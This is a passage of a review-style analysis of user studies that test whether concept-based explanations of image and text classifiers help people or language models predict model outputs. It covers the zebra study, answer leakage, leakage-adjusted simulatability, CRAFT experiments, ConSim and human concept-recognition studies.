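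This imbalance doesn't weaken the main finding. The people who did best knew the least about interpretability, so greater expertise cannot explain their success. Average experience with deep learning was also similar across the groups, at 3.3, 4.1 and 3.6 years.

Two further discrepancies matter less. The main text gives the number of researchers among the participants as 38, and the supplement gives it as 30 (11, 12 and 7 in the three groups). The main text and supplement also appear to name different networks, Inception-v1 and Inception-v3. The 77.9% accuracy that participants read about is that of version 3. Keras, a software library that distributes trained networks, lists exactly this figure for it, and Kornblith (2019) gives 78.0% for version 3 and 69.8% for the public copy of version 1. If the scores had come from one network and the predictions from the other, participants would have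 seen explanations of the wrong model. A slip in the text is much more likely, especially since the scores helped people so much.

### What the design leaves open

The study can show that local scores help people who already have the global explanation. Because no group received the local scores alone, it cannot show that the combination works better than local scores alone. People with only the local plots might also have reached 0.82.

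Participants in the third group did report using both explanations, giving more weight to the local scores of concepts that mattered globally. This fits the idea that the global explanation helps people read the local one. However, Schrouff and colleagues had told them in the instructions that the meaning of a concept's score depended partly on its global importance, so participants may partly have been repeating the instructions. The extra weighting should also be unnecessary, because an ICS score already includes how strongly the concept affects the output, and a person who multiplies it by global importance counts that influence twice.

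Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured local information, because every question was about one image. Global explanations would be more useful for other tasks, such as checking whether a classifier generally relies on the background, where a person would learn more from a summary of many photos than from any single one. The poor result for global explanations therefore applies to predicting individual answers, not to every use of them.

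The study also covers only one class and one network. Zebras are unusually convenient for concept explanations because they have a distinctive feature with a common name and a ready set of pictures to represent it. Choosing six concepts that distinguish one breed of terrier from another would be harder. All the participants worked with machine learning. People without that background might struggle to compare a coloured line with a grey distribution in the plots, or might need more than 15 minutes of instruction.

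Finally, 32 of the people who expressed interest did not finish, and the supplement does not break them down by group. The third group had the most material and ended up the smallest. If its less patient members gave up more often than those in the other groups, the participants who remained would have been more careful on average. This could explain some of the 17-point gap, but probably not all of it.

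### Later versions and replications

The January 2022 version of Schrouff and colleagues' paper is the latest, so the inconsistencies remain uncorrected. Google's research site lists the paper under 2021, with no later edition.

There also appears to be no replication of the zebra study. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had applied simulatability to concept explanations before, which overlooks the zebra study. Their 2026 follow-up includes a replication of *ConSim* but not of the zebra study.

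The evaluation of Visual-TCAV by De Santis and colleagues is closer in subject because it covers concept explanations of single images. It tested whether people could tell from an explanation which concept mattered more to the network. They were correct in 98.33% of cases with Visual-TCAV, 71.67% with Grad-CAM (a common kind of heatmap), and 65.83% with integrated gradients. But a person can correctly tell from an explanation that stripes mattered more than the background and still not know whether the network answered "zebra".

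## Did the per-image scores explain the model or give away its answer?

For every test image, the participants who did best in the zebra study saw a plot calculated from the very output they were trying to guess. Their 82% accuracy could mean that the concept scores helped them understand the network, or that the plots leaked its answer. The argument for leakage runs as follows:

1. An ICS score measures how the network's zebra output changes between a reference input and the image. Nobody can calculate it without running the network on that image.
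2. The scores tend to be close to zero when the zebra output is low and larger when it is high.
3. Participants knew how to read them, because Schrouff and colleagues had explained what positive and negative scores meant and had shown the plots next to the network's answers on the three practice photos.
4. A participant could therefore predict well by reading the plots, and learn nothing that would help with a photo that came without one.

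This argument is an inference from the paper's formulas and instructions. Schrouff and colleagues did not test for leakage, and they take the gain as evidence that their method is useful.

### Why the scores follow the output

The study's network has 1,000 classes, so the two-class formula, in which the sign of the scores is the model's answer, does not apply. The scores are still linked to the answer, but more weakly, because of how such a network calculates probabilities.

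The network first gives each class a raw score, then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *p* is the current probability of "zebra", its slope in the direction of a concept is

slope = *p* × (*r* − *r̄*),

where *r* is the rate at which the raw zebra score rises in that direction, and *r̄* is the average of the same rate over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Since *p* multiplies everything else, a tiny zebra probability makes the slope tiny for every concept, and with it the ICS score, which depends on the average slope along the path from the reference.

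Suppose two photos are equally striped, each 0.5 further along the "striped" CAV than the reference, and *r* − *r̄* is 2 everywhere. On the first photo, the zebra probability averages 0.08 along the path, so "striped" scores 0.5 × 2 × 0.08 = 0.08. On the second, some other class dominates and the zebra probability averages 0.001, so "striped" scores 0.001. The plots differ even though the stripes are the same, and the difference is a good clue to which photo the network calls a zebra.

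One of the paper's own examples fits this pattern, a photo of a cross between a zebra and a donkey that neither the network nor most participants labelled "zebra". All the concept scores, even the one for "animal", were near zero and inside the grey area for random concepts. The zebra probability may have been so low that no concept could score far from zero, which is a simpler explanation than the network failing to detect the animal. Schrouff and colleagues chose this single image as an illustration, so it cannot show how often flat plots went with the answer "not zebra".

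### How strong are the objections to the leakage argument?

With 1,000 classes, participants could not always be sure of the model's prediction from the plots. A zebra probability above 0.5 guarantees that "zebra" is the top-1 prediction, but at 0.3 another class may have a higher probability. The scores probably also had mixed signs, which the two-class formula rules out, because some participants described giving a positive score for "animal" more weight than a negative one for "colour". So participants could not tell the answer from the sign of a single score, but the sizes of the scores could still have given them a strong hint.

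If the plots had given away every answer, accuracy should also have been close to 100%, not 82%. This rules out complete leakage that everyone could decode. To see how much partial leakage would be enough, suppose the plots gave away the answer on a share *s* of the images, and on the rest people did no better than the group with only the global explanation, which scored 65%. Then

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.65,

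which equals 0.82 when *s* is about 0.49. Plots that revealed the answer on half the images and taught people nothing would account for the whole gain.

Participants' accounts of their reasoning are also ambiguous. Some reported weighting the local scores by the global ones, which suggests that they thought about the concepts and did not just look for a line far to the right. But a weighted sum is also a sensible way to reconstruct the model's output. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal showed people made this calculation explicit by listing the feature weights, their sum and the predicted output. ICS scores don't add up to the output, so their sum is a rougher guide, but participants who weighted them carefully may still just have been better at working out the model's answer.

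Other participants wondered whether scores near zero meant "not zebra", since the network might be relying on a concept outside the list of six. They were evidently cautious about reading the answer off the plots, but the plots could still have hinted at it. If scores near zero usually did mean "not zebra", distrusting them made these participants' predictions less accurate.

Schrouff and colleagues suspect that these doubts explain why the scores helped so little on images that the network got wrong. That result seems to count against the leakage argument, because a plot that gives away the network's output should do so whether the output is right or wrong. The argument could still hold if many of the errors were zebras that the network missed. The plots for those images would be flat, and participants who saw a zebra in the photo and distrusted flat plots would wrongly predict that the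 network would answer "zebra".

Partial leakage is therefore enough to explain the gain, but the study cannot show that leakage caused it. The same six lines on the plot both hinted at the answer and gave information about the concepts, and no group of participants received only one of the two.

### Taking the explanations away before the test

The most direct remedy is to show explanations only in the learning phase, as Hase and Bansal did and as Poché and colleagues did in *ConSim*. By contrast, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, left explanations in the test inputs of a model that had to predict another model's outputs. Their explanations highlighted words of the input, and they argued that highlights cannot leak the label because they contain no additional information. The words are already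 in the text, but which ones are highlighted depends on the model. According to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), methods that learn which features to select can end up encoding the prediction in the selection instead of finding the relevant features. ICS was not trained to do this, but its scores are numbers that the photo does not contain, so their argument about highlights would not apply to them anyway.

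Withholding explanations at test doesn't stop every kind of leakage. In some *ConSim* experiments, the language models had to predict labels such as "Class_0" instead of real class names, so that they could not simply solve the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only names the class, for example by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real concept method because it revealed what the labels meant during the learning phase. Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately leaky explanation like this as a comparison whenever a study hides the class names.

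### Control groups for the zebra study

The zebra study had no such comparison. The obvious one would be a group that sees the global explanation, with only the network's zebra probability replacing the six local scores. If this group matched the 82%, there would be no evidence that the concept scores help more than the probability does.

The probability may be too good a clue. It reveals the answer in every case above 0.5 and in most cases near zero, so the group might well score above 90%. That would show that one exact number reveals the answer better than six noisy ones, but not whether the six did anything besides reveal it.

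A fairer comparison would keep the plots but replace the concept names with the letters A to F. The rule "answer 'zebra' if any line is well to the right of the grey area" works just as well with letters. If people with lettered plots also reached 82%, the concept names would have added nothing. If they did worse, the difference would measure how much the names helped, for instance by letting people check a score for "striped" against the stripes they could see.

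### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for studies that do show explanations at test. They worked with explanations in ordinary language, which leak very often. By their estimate, about 85% of the explanations that people wrote for a set of common-sense questions gave away the answer. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was about 97%. Removing all leaking explanations would leave little to study, so they calculate a score, LAS, as follows:

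1. A simulator, which can be a person or a model, predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
2. If the simulator is right from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. Otherwise it counts as non-leaking.
3. Within each group, the gain is the accuracy with both minus the accuracy with the input alone.
4. LAS is the plain average of the two gains, however many items each group contains.

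An invented example with 100 items shows the effect:

| | Items | Accuracy from input alone | Accuracy from input and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 0.65 | 0.95 | +0.30 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| All items, unadjusted | 100 | 0.64 | 0.86 | +0.22 |
| LAS | | | | +0.10 |

The adjustment can change which explanations score best. On the common-sense questions, Hase and colleagues tested a model that chose an answer first and then wrote an explanation to justify it. The simulator predicted 92.3% of the outputs with these explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the human ones had a LAS of 14.7.

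The simulator in these experiments was a language model, T5. To check it, Hase, Zhang and Xie did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items. They agreed with T5 about whether an explanation leaked the answer in 78% of cases, and in most of the disagreements T5 had missed a leak.

LAS reduces the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it, because half the score still comes from items where the explanation gives away the answer. The score also becomes unstable when nearly all the explanations leak. If 97% of the plots in a 40-image study leaked, half the score would depend on the one image that didn't. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) mentions the objection that frequent leakage may cancel the benefit of averaging.

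To calculate LAS for the zebra task, researchers would need an extra group of people who see the plots without the photos. Several people would have to judge each plot before researchers could call it leaking, because someone guessing on a yes-or-no question such as "zebra or not" is right half the time. *WeNLEX* (2026) uses similar conditions for chest X-rays, with a medical vision-language model in place of people. The model has to recover a classifier's output from the image, a written explanation, or both.

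### Asking about a changed input

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction test. In forward simulation, which the zebra study used, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. A comparison group does the same without the explanation. Because both groups know the original output, an explanation can't give people an advantage just by revealing it.

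Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this design to test how well language models explain their own answers. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

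normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. So explanations can carry useful information beyond the answer, at least when the predictors are language models.

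The evidence from people is weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 participants predict a language model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be due to chance with 700 questions in each condition. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the same study, language models acting as judges gained about 15 to 30 points from the explanations, so their gains are a poor guide to people's.

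A counterfactual test could show everyone a photo of a zebra and the network's answer, and give one group the concept scores as well. Participants would then predict whether the answer changes when the savannah is replaced with a car park. The scores could still give away part of the answer, because they may reveal how close the original decision was, and close decisions change more easily. Telling both groups the original zebra probability would remove that advantage.

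### When leakage matters

In practice, people who can see a local explanation can nearly always see the model's output too, because both come from running the network on the same image. Outside an experiment, people rarely see the scores without the answer, as the third group in the zebra study did. A plot that reveals the label "zebra" does no harm to someone who can already see that label.

Hase and colleagues likewise do not regard an explanation as bad because it leaks the model's answer. A good reason for a conclusion often makes the conclusion obvious, so an explanation should be judged by whether it contains anything more. In the zebra study, leakage would not make the ICS scores wrong. It would suggest that they track the network's output, which a meaningless explanation could not do.

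Leakage matters when researchers use prediction accuracy to show that people understand a model, or to choose between explanation methods. The method that reveals the most about the answer then tends to score highest. Asking people which explanations they like doesn't solve the problem. In the ratings Hase and colleagues collected, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

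Explaining only one chosen class can also mislead people who rely on the explanation instead of the full input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe how methods that do this, including LIME and integrated gradients, can hide evidence against that class. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the notes include "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may look more like 80%. They recommend methods that consider all classes and favor features that keep each class's probability close to its value for the full input.

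## Does the local explanation still help when it is shown only during learning?

Two experiments compared global explanations alone with global and local explanations together, and showed them only during learning. Any benefit at the prediction stage therefore had to come from earlier learning. Fel and colleagues asked people to predict the outputs of image classifiers. Adding local explanations raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points in one task and made almost no difference in the other two. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers and found no benefit from adding local explanations.

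### Three tasks for online workers

The procedure for the image experiment comes from Colin and colleagues, who designed it to test heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $1.40 each for five to eight minutes. The study had three tasks:

- Husky or wolf: a network tells the two animals apart by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. Participants who notice this can predict its mistakes.
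- Leaves: a network sorts leaves from two plant families, apparently by fine details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- Kit fox or red fox: a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet often confuses these two species, and it is hard to see why.

With three sessions of five studied and seven new images, each person made 21 predictions. Participants never saw the true labels.

To screen out online workers who clicked through the study without reading it, Colin and colleagues began with a practice task and a quiz, and included one of the studied images in each test as a catch question. They excluded anyone who failed at any stage, which left 723 people, or about 30 for each of the eight conditions in each task.

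Six of the conditions used different kinds of heatmap, and one used no explanation. In the remaining condition, participants saw a map of whatever stands out to the eye in a picture, unrelated to the classifier. If heatmaps helped merely by making people look harder, this map should have helped too, but participants who saw it did slightly worse than those without explanations in the two animal tasks and about the same on leaves.

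### What the utility score measures

The utility score for each session is accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. Colin and colleagues combine the three sessions by taking the area under the curve of the session scores, which is close to a plain average. People who learn fast therefore get a better score than people who reach the same accuracy only in the last session.

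The highest possible utility score depends on how well people predict without explanations. Their accuracy without explanations averaged 61.6% for huskies and wolves, 75.2% for leaves and 59.9% for foxes. Perfect predictions would give scores of 1.62, 1.33 and 1.67 respectively, so a score of 1.15 is a better result on leaves than on huskies and wolves.

For huskies and wolves, three kinds of heatmap did significantly better than no explanation. The best was Grad-CAM, which produces coarse patches. For leaves, Grad-CAM's gain was not significant, and finer maps did best, including the simple pixel gradients, which were among the least useful for huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit a large feature such as the background, and fine maps suit a small one such as a leaf vein. For foxes, no heatmap helped significantly.

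### Why heatmaps failed on foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons for the failure on foxes, one of which was that the heatmaps might not reflect what the network relied on. A common test is to delete the pixels a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. The fox heatmaps did not stand out on this test. In the other two tasks, some of the heatmaps that did best on the test were among the least useful to people.

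Another possible reason was that the maps were too complicated to read. The researchers roughly measured complexity by how well each map's image file compressed, but this measure did not distinguish the fox task from the others either.

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. To test this, they cut out the regions that the heatmaps marked as most important and measured how similar these looked in the two classes. The similarity scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. They conclude that heatmaps may stop being useful once the marked regions look too much alike.

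The leaf results don't fit this idea well. With integrated gradients, the marked regions of the two plant families had a similarity of 0.411, slightly above every score in the fox task, yet the method significantly improved people's predictions on leaves. The three tasks also differ in many other ways, such as the network and people's familiarity with the objects, so similarity is only one possible reason for the failure.

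An explanation that shows people what the network detected would provide a more direct test, and concept explanations are supposed to do that. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis, presents CRAFT as a response to heatmaps' failure to do so.

### How CRAFT finds, ranks and locates concepts

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. Take the images to which the network gives a certain label, including those where the label is wrong. Cut them into crops and record the activations of each crop at one layer. The result is a table *A* with one row per crop.
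2. Approximate this table as a product, *A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ, in which no entry of *U* or *W* is negative. Each column of *W* is a direction in the activations, which serves as a concept. Each row of *U* lists how much of each concept one crop contains. Because nothing is negative, concepts can only add up and never cancel out. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts.
3. Rank the concepts by how much the network's output depends on them. To do this, multiply the amounts in *U* by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and see how the output changes.
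4. For a given image, calculate how much of each concept it contains, and trace each amount back to the pixels to get a concept attribution map.

The measure in step 3 is the total Sobol index. For concept *i*, it is

(average variance of the output when only concept *i* varies) / (variance of the output when all concepts vary).

Suppose the output is 3*m*₁ + *m*₂, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the random numbers for two concepts. Variance grows with the square of a coefficient, so the concepts contribute to the variance in a ratio of 9 to 1, and their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. In a real network, concepts can also interact. For example, "ears" might affect the output only when "fur" is present. The total index of each concept then includes this shared effect.

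The ranking and the crops that illustrate each concept are the global explanation. The maps from step 4 are the local explanation. They show where a concept is in the image but, unlike the ICS scores in the zebra study, not how much it contributed to the answer.

### Global concepts with and without the maps

Fel and colleagues showed one group only the global concepts and another both the concepts and the maps. A third group saw global concepts from ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and groups similar segments. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sessions, with the utility score in brackets. The figures for no explanation and for Grad-CAM come from the earlier study by Colin and colleagues.

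| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| Heatmap only (Grad-CAM) | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Global concepts only (ACE) | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| Global concepts only (CRAFT) | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| Global concepts and local maps (CRAFT) | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |
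| Effect of adding the maps, in points | +9.6 | +1.5 | −0.6 |

A utility score is a group's average accuracy divided by the average accuracy of participants who saw no explanations. In the husky task, for example, the group with both kinds of explanation scored 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% in the three sessions, an average of 94.5%. Participants without explanations scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. Dividing 94.5 by 61.6 gives a utility score of 1.53.

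In the husky task, the maps added about two correct predictions out of 21. The network was wrong on half the images, so some of these added predictions must have been of its errors. Even someone who predicts all of the network's right answers must also predict 89% of its errors to reach 94.5% overall. The corresponding minimum for the group with only global concepts is 70%. In the zebra study, by contrast, most of the improvement was on images that the network got right. A single flaw, such as reliance on the background, is probably easier to learn than the assorted mistakes in that study.

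On leaves, the maps seem to have helped people only at the start. After the first five examples, the group with maps scored 86.2% and the group without them 78.8%. The group without maps then improved to 85.5% and finally 89.4%, while the group with maps stayed at about the same level and scored 85.5% in the last session. That final difference of four points could easily be chance, since each session had only seven test images and each group had about 30 people. But there is no sign that the maps gave people a better understanding of the network in the end.

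On foxes, all three groups with concept explanations did worse than people without explanations, and the two CRAFT groups were close to chance (50%). Accuracy was about the same with CRAFT as with Grad-CAM, though concepts should have helped here if heatmaps failed because they don't show what the network detected. Either this missing information was not the main problem, or the crops did not convey it clearly enough for people to use it.

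Grad-CAM is the only local explanation in the table that participants saw without a global one. But it marks the pixels that support the answer, whereas the CRAFT maps show each concept separately, so comparing Grad-CAM with the full CRAFT explanation doesn't measure what global concepts add to local explanations.

In all three tasks, the method used to find the concepts affected people's scores more than adding the maps did. Among people who saw only global concepts, those shown CRAFT's scored 14 points higher than those shown ACE's on huskies and wolves, and about six points higher in the other two tasks. A finding about global explanations from one method may therefore not hold for those from another.

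### How reliable is the gain?

Fel and colleagues say that their method brings a significant improvement in two of the three tasks, but this refers to the comparison with other methods and with no explanation. They report no test of the difference between the two CRAFT groups, and the group sizes were modest:

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global concepts only | 22 | 31 | 26 |
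| Global concepts and local maps | 32 | 32 | 22 |

As a rough calculation, if individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the 9.6-point gain in the husky task would be 2.9 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

The scores may have varied more than that, because the task depends on noticing one thing, the background. Suppose that people who noticed it got every prediction right and everyone else scored 50%. The averages would then mean that about 15 of the 22 people with only global concepts noticed the background, compared with about 28 of the 32 with maps. The gain would be only 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual threshold for significance. So the maps probably helped, but the published figures are not enough to be sure.

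The results for leaves and foxes are also imprecise. With the same standard deviation of 12 points, a 95% interval for the effect of the maps would run from about −4 to +7 points on leaves and from −7 to +6 on foxes. These intervals rule out a gain as large as the 17 points in the zebra study, but not a gain of a few points.

One of the reported group sizes for the husky task is also unclear, because Fel and colleagues give a total of 84 participants but their three groups add up to 76. Comparisons with people who saw no explanation have a further weakness, because those people took part in the earlier study by Colin and colleagues, which recruited differently. It required most workers to have completed 10,000 jobs on the platform, while Fel and colleagues required 5,000. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two CRAFT groups, since both took part in the later study.

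Finally, the group with maps had more to look at. The uninformative heatmap in the earlier study suggests that extra material alone doesn't improve predictions. No group saw the global concepts with meaningless concept maps, which would have been a closer control.

### Language models in place of people

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues used language models instead of human participants so that they could compare many explanation methods at once. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and ran more than 23,000 prompts with it for about $7. The classifiers sorted texts instead of images: short biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment, and tweets by emotion.

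A complete prompt has three parts:

1. A description of the task, with or without a global explanation. The global explanation lists the most important concepts for each class. In the version that worked best, five words that strongly activate a concept serve as its description.
2. Twenty texts with the classifier's answers, with or without local explanations. A local explanation lists the concepts that mattered for that text and rates each on a four-step scale from "−−" to "++".
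3. Twenty new texts without explanations, for which the language model has to predict the classifier's answers.

The classifier had misclassified half of the 40 texts. Some prompts used the classes' real names, such as "surgeon", and others used only labels such as "Class_0".

With real names, explanations made no measurable difference. Poché and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself and ignored the explanations. With hidden names, explanations clearly improved the predictions, but local explanations did not seem to add anything to global ones. The analysis counts how often one type of prompt beats another, so it shows which type is better, but not how large a benefit from local explanations the experiment could have missed.

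Even if local explanations can help people with images, they might have had little to add in this experiment. With the class names hidden, the main difficulty was working out what the labels meant, and a global explanation that links "Class_0" to words such as "surgery" and "hospital" already solves this. The improvement from global explanations may also come from decoding the labels rather than from understanding the classifier.

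The local explanations also added little new information. Poché and colleagues calculate a local score by multiplying the amount of a concept in the text by its effect on the output. They extract the concepts just before the classifier's last step, which is roughly a weighted sum, so a concept's effect changes little from one text to the next. Since the global explanation already gives these effects, a local one mostly adds how much of each concept a text contains, which a language model can estimate by reading the text. But people looking at a photo of a husky may overlook the snow in the background until a map marks it.

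### Newer simulators

For the same comparison, Poché and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini. They also used two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, but only with global explanations. The three models ranked the concept extraction methods in a similar order, but this doesn't show whether Gemini would have benefited from local explanations.

The follow-up by Poché and colleagues, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, fills this gap with four newer language models. They used 50 random selections of texts for each classification problem instead of five, and they compared each type of explanation with a prompt that had the same examples but no explanations. These are the results with real class names:

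| Simulator | Global explanations against none | Global and local explanations against none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| Phi-4 | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| Gemma-4-12B | No significant difference | Significantly better |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |

The row for Gemma does not establish that local explanations made the difference, because an effect can narrowly reach significance in one condition and narrowly miss it in the other even if the two conditions hardly differ. Finding out whether local explanations add anything would require a direct test between the two kinds of prompt, which Poché and colleagues do not report. Any difference is likely to be small, since concept explanations of all kinds generally raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points for the three models that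 benefited.

The follow-up also supports the suspicion that language models solve the classification task themselves. On IMDB film reviews, their answers matched the true sentiment almost every time but matched the classifier's answers only 45% to 53% of the time. The classifier was wrong on half the reviews, so a model that always gave the true label would match it about half the time. Telling the models to imitate a classifier, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

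Even the content of the explanations seemed to matter little. In one set of biographies, the simulators had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described a concept that supports "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Averaged over the prompts, Qwen's accuracy was 71.2% with both methods.

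Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The language models did less well there on their own, which left more room for improvement. Poché and colleagues recommend using tasks like this and including more of the classifier's errors. They caution that their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

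### Would people have given the same result?

No people took part in either *ConSim* or its follow-up. Poché and colleagues cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) as evidence that language models can stand in for people. That study repeated an earlier user study with language models as the participants. The models rated how helpful explanations were, made predictions and stated their confidence, and their answers correlated strongly with those of people. But the study did not involve concepts; it compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe how a different input would have changed the outcome. Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank the methods in *ConSim* the same way language models do.

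It is unclear whether testing explanations on language models would overestimate or underestimate how much the explanations help people. If language models generally got more out of explanations than people do, an explanation that doesn't help a language model would be unlikely to help a person. But in *ConSim* with real class names, the models may have ignored the explanations because they could already classify the texts. People who can't tell how a network sorts leaves have more reason to study an explanation, so they might benefit where a language model does not.

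## Why might a global concept explanation fail to help, or even hurt?

In the zebra study, people who saw only the global explanation did slightly worse than people who saw no explanation (65% against 69%). To use a global explanation on a new photo, a person needs to know how much each concept counts towards the class and how strongly the network detects that concept in the photo. The explanation gives only the first, so people judge the second by eye, and their judgment may not match what the network detects.

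### Weights and detection

Suppose a network gives each concept a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present) and answers "zebra" when 2 × animal + 3 × striped + 1 × savannah comes to more than 4. The photo shows a zebra far away on a grassy plain. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Concept | Weight | What the person sees | What the network detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
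| Striped | 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Savannah | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Answer | | "Zebra" | "Not zebra" |

The person has the right weights, adds them up correctly and still makes the wrong prediction. To predict correctly, they would have to rate the stripes below one third, even though they can see the stripes in the image. A local explanation would correct the error by showing that stripes added only 0.3 to the total.

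Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), use the same kind of sum to test explanations. They argue that any formula for getting the model's output from an explanation represents the calculation a reader has to do in their head, so the formula should be as simple as possible.

Similarly, in the zebra study, Schrouff and colleagues told the global-only group to try to detect whether the model was identifying the concepts in each image, but gave them no information about what the model had detected.

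On this account, a global explanation could also do harm. Schrouff and colleagues told all three groups that the network might miss a zebra seen from very far away. Someone with only this hint might correctly predict a miss. The global-only group also read that clearly visible stripes make "zebra" more likely, which could have led some of them to wrongly predict that the network would recognize the zebra. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

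### Do people detect what the network detects?

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the detection step almost in isolation. 125 online workers looked at photos of scenes such as shops and bedrooms and marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were in each photo. Software multiplied their answers by the weights and displayed a score for each of four possible classes. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

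The study used only photos on which the weights give the network's class the highest score when every concept is marked correctly, as the supplement to the conference version, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), points out. Participants also had no arithmetic to do, so only mistakes in recognising concepts could lead to a wrong prediction.

| Explanation | Participants | Concepts in the photo that people recognised | Median time per photo | Correct predictions |
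|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the concepts were quite useful, but recognition errors alone led to a wrong prediction on more than a third of the photos. Longer lists made people slower and worse at recognising concepts but hardly changed their predictions, possibly because each concept on a long list carries less weight, so missing one matters less.

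Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, knowing that longer explanations matched the model more often. Of those asked, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32.

The zebra study used only six concepts, so an overlong list cannot explain its result. But even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present. The experiment with eight concepts counted a concept as present if human annotators had labelled it. Predicting a network is harder, because people have to guess which concepts the network detected, and these may differ from the annotators' labels.

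*HIVE* (2021), a set of user studies of visual explanations, comes closer to that problem. One of the classifiers it covers, ProtoTree, identifies birds by checking whether a photo contains patches that resemble stored pieces of training photos, called prototypes. Each check leads to the next until the classifier reaches a species. Participants made the last two checks themselves, choosing one of four species by deciding whether each prototype was present. Even on photos the classifier had got right, they chose the correct species only 33.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. If both checks were equally hard and the errors unrelated, participants got each yes-or-no decision right about 58% of the time.

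The participants understood the procedure, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. They had trouble seeing the similarities that the classifier detected. Their ratings of how similar the patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with the classifier's scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that such fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people differ widely when they put numbers on vague qualities. This objection weakens the correlation as evidence, but it does not apply to the 33.8%, which comes from yes-or-no decisions.

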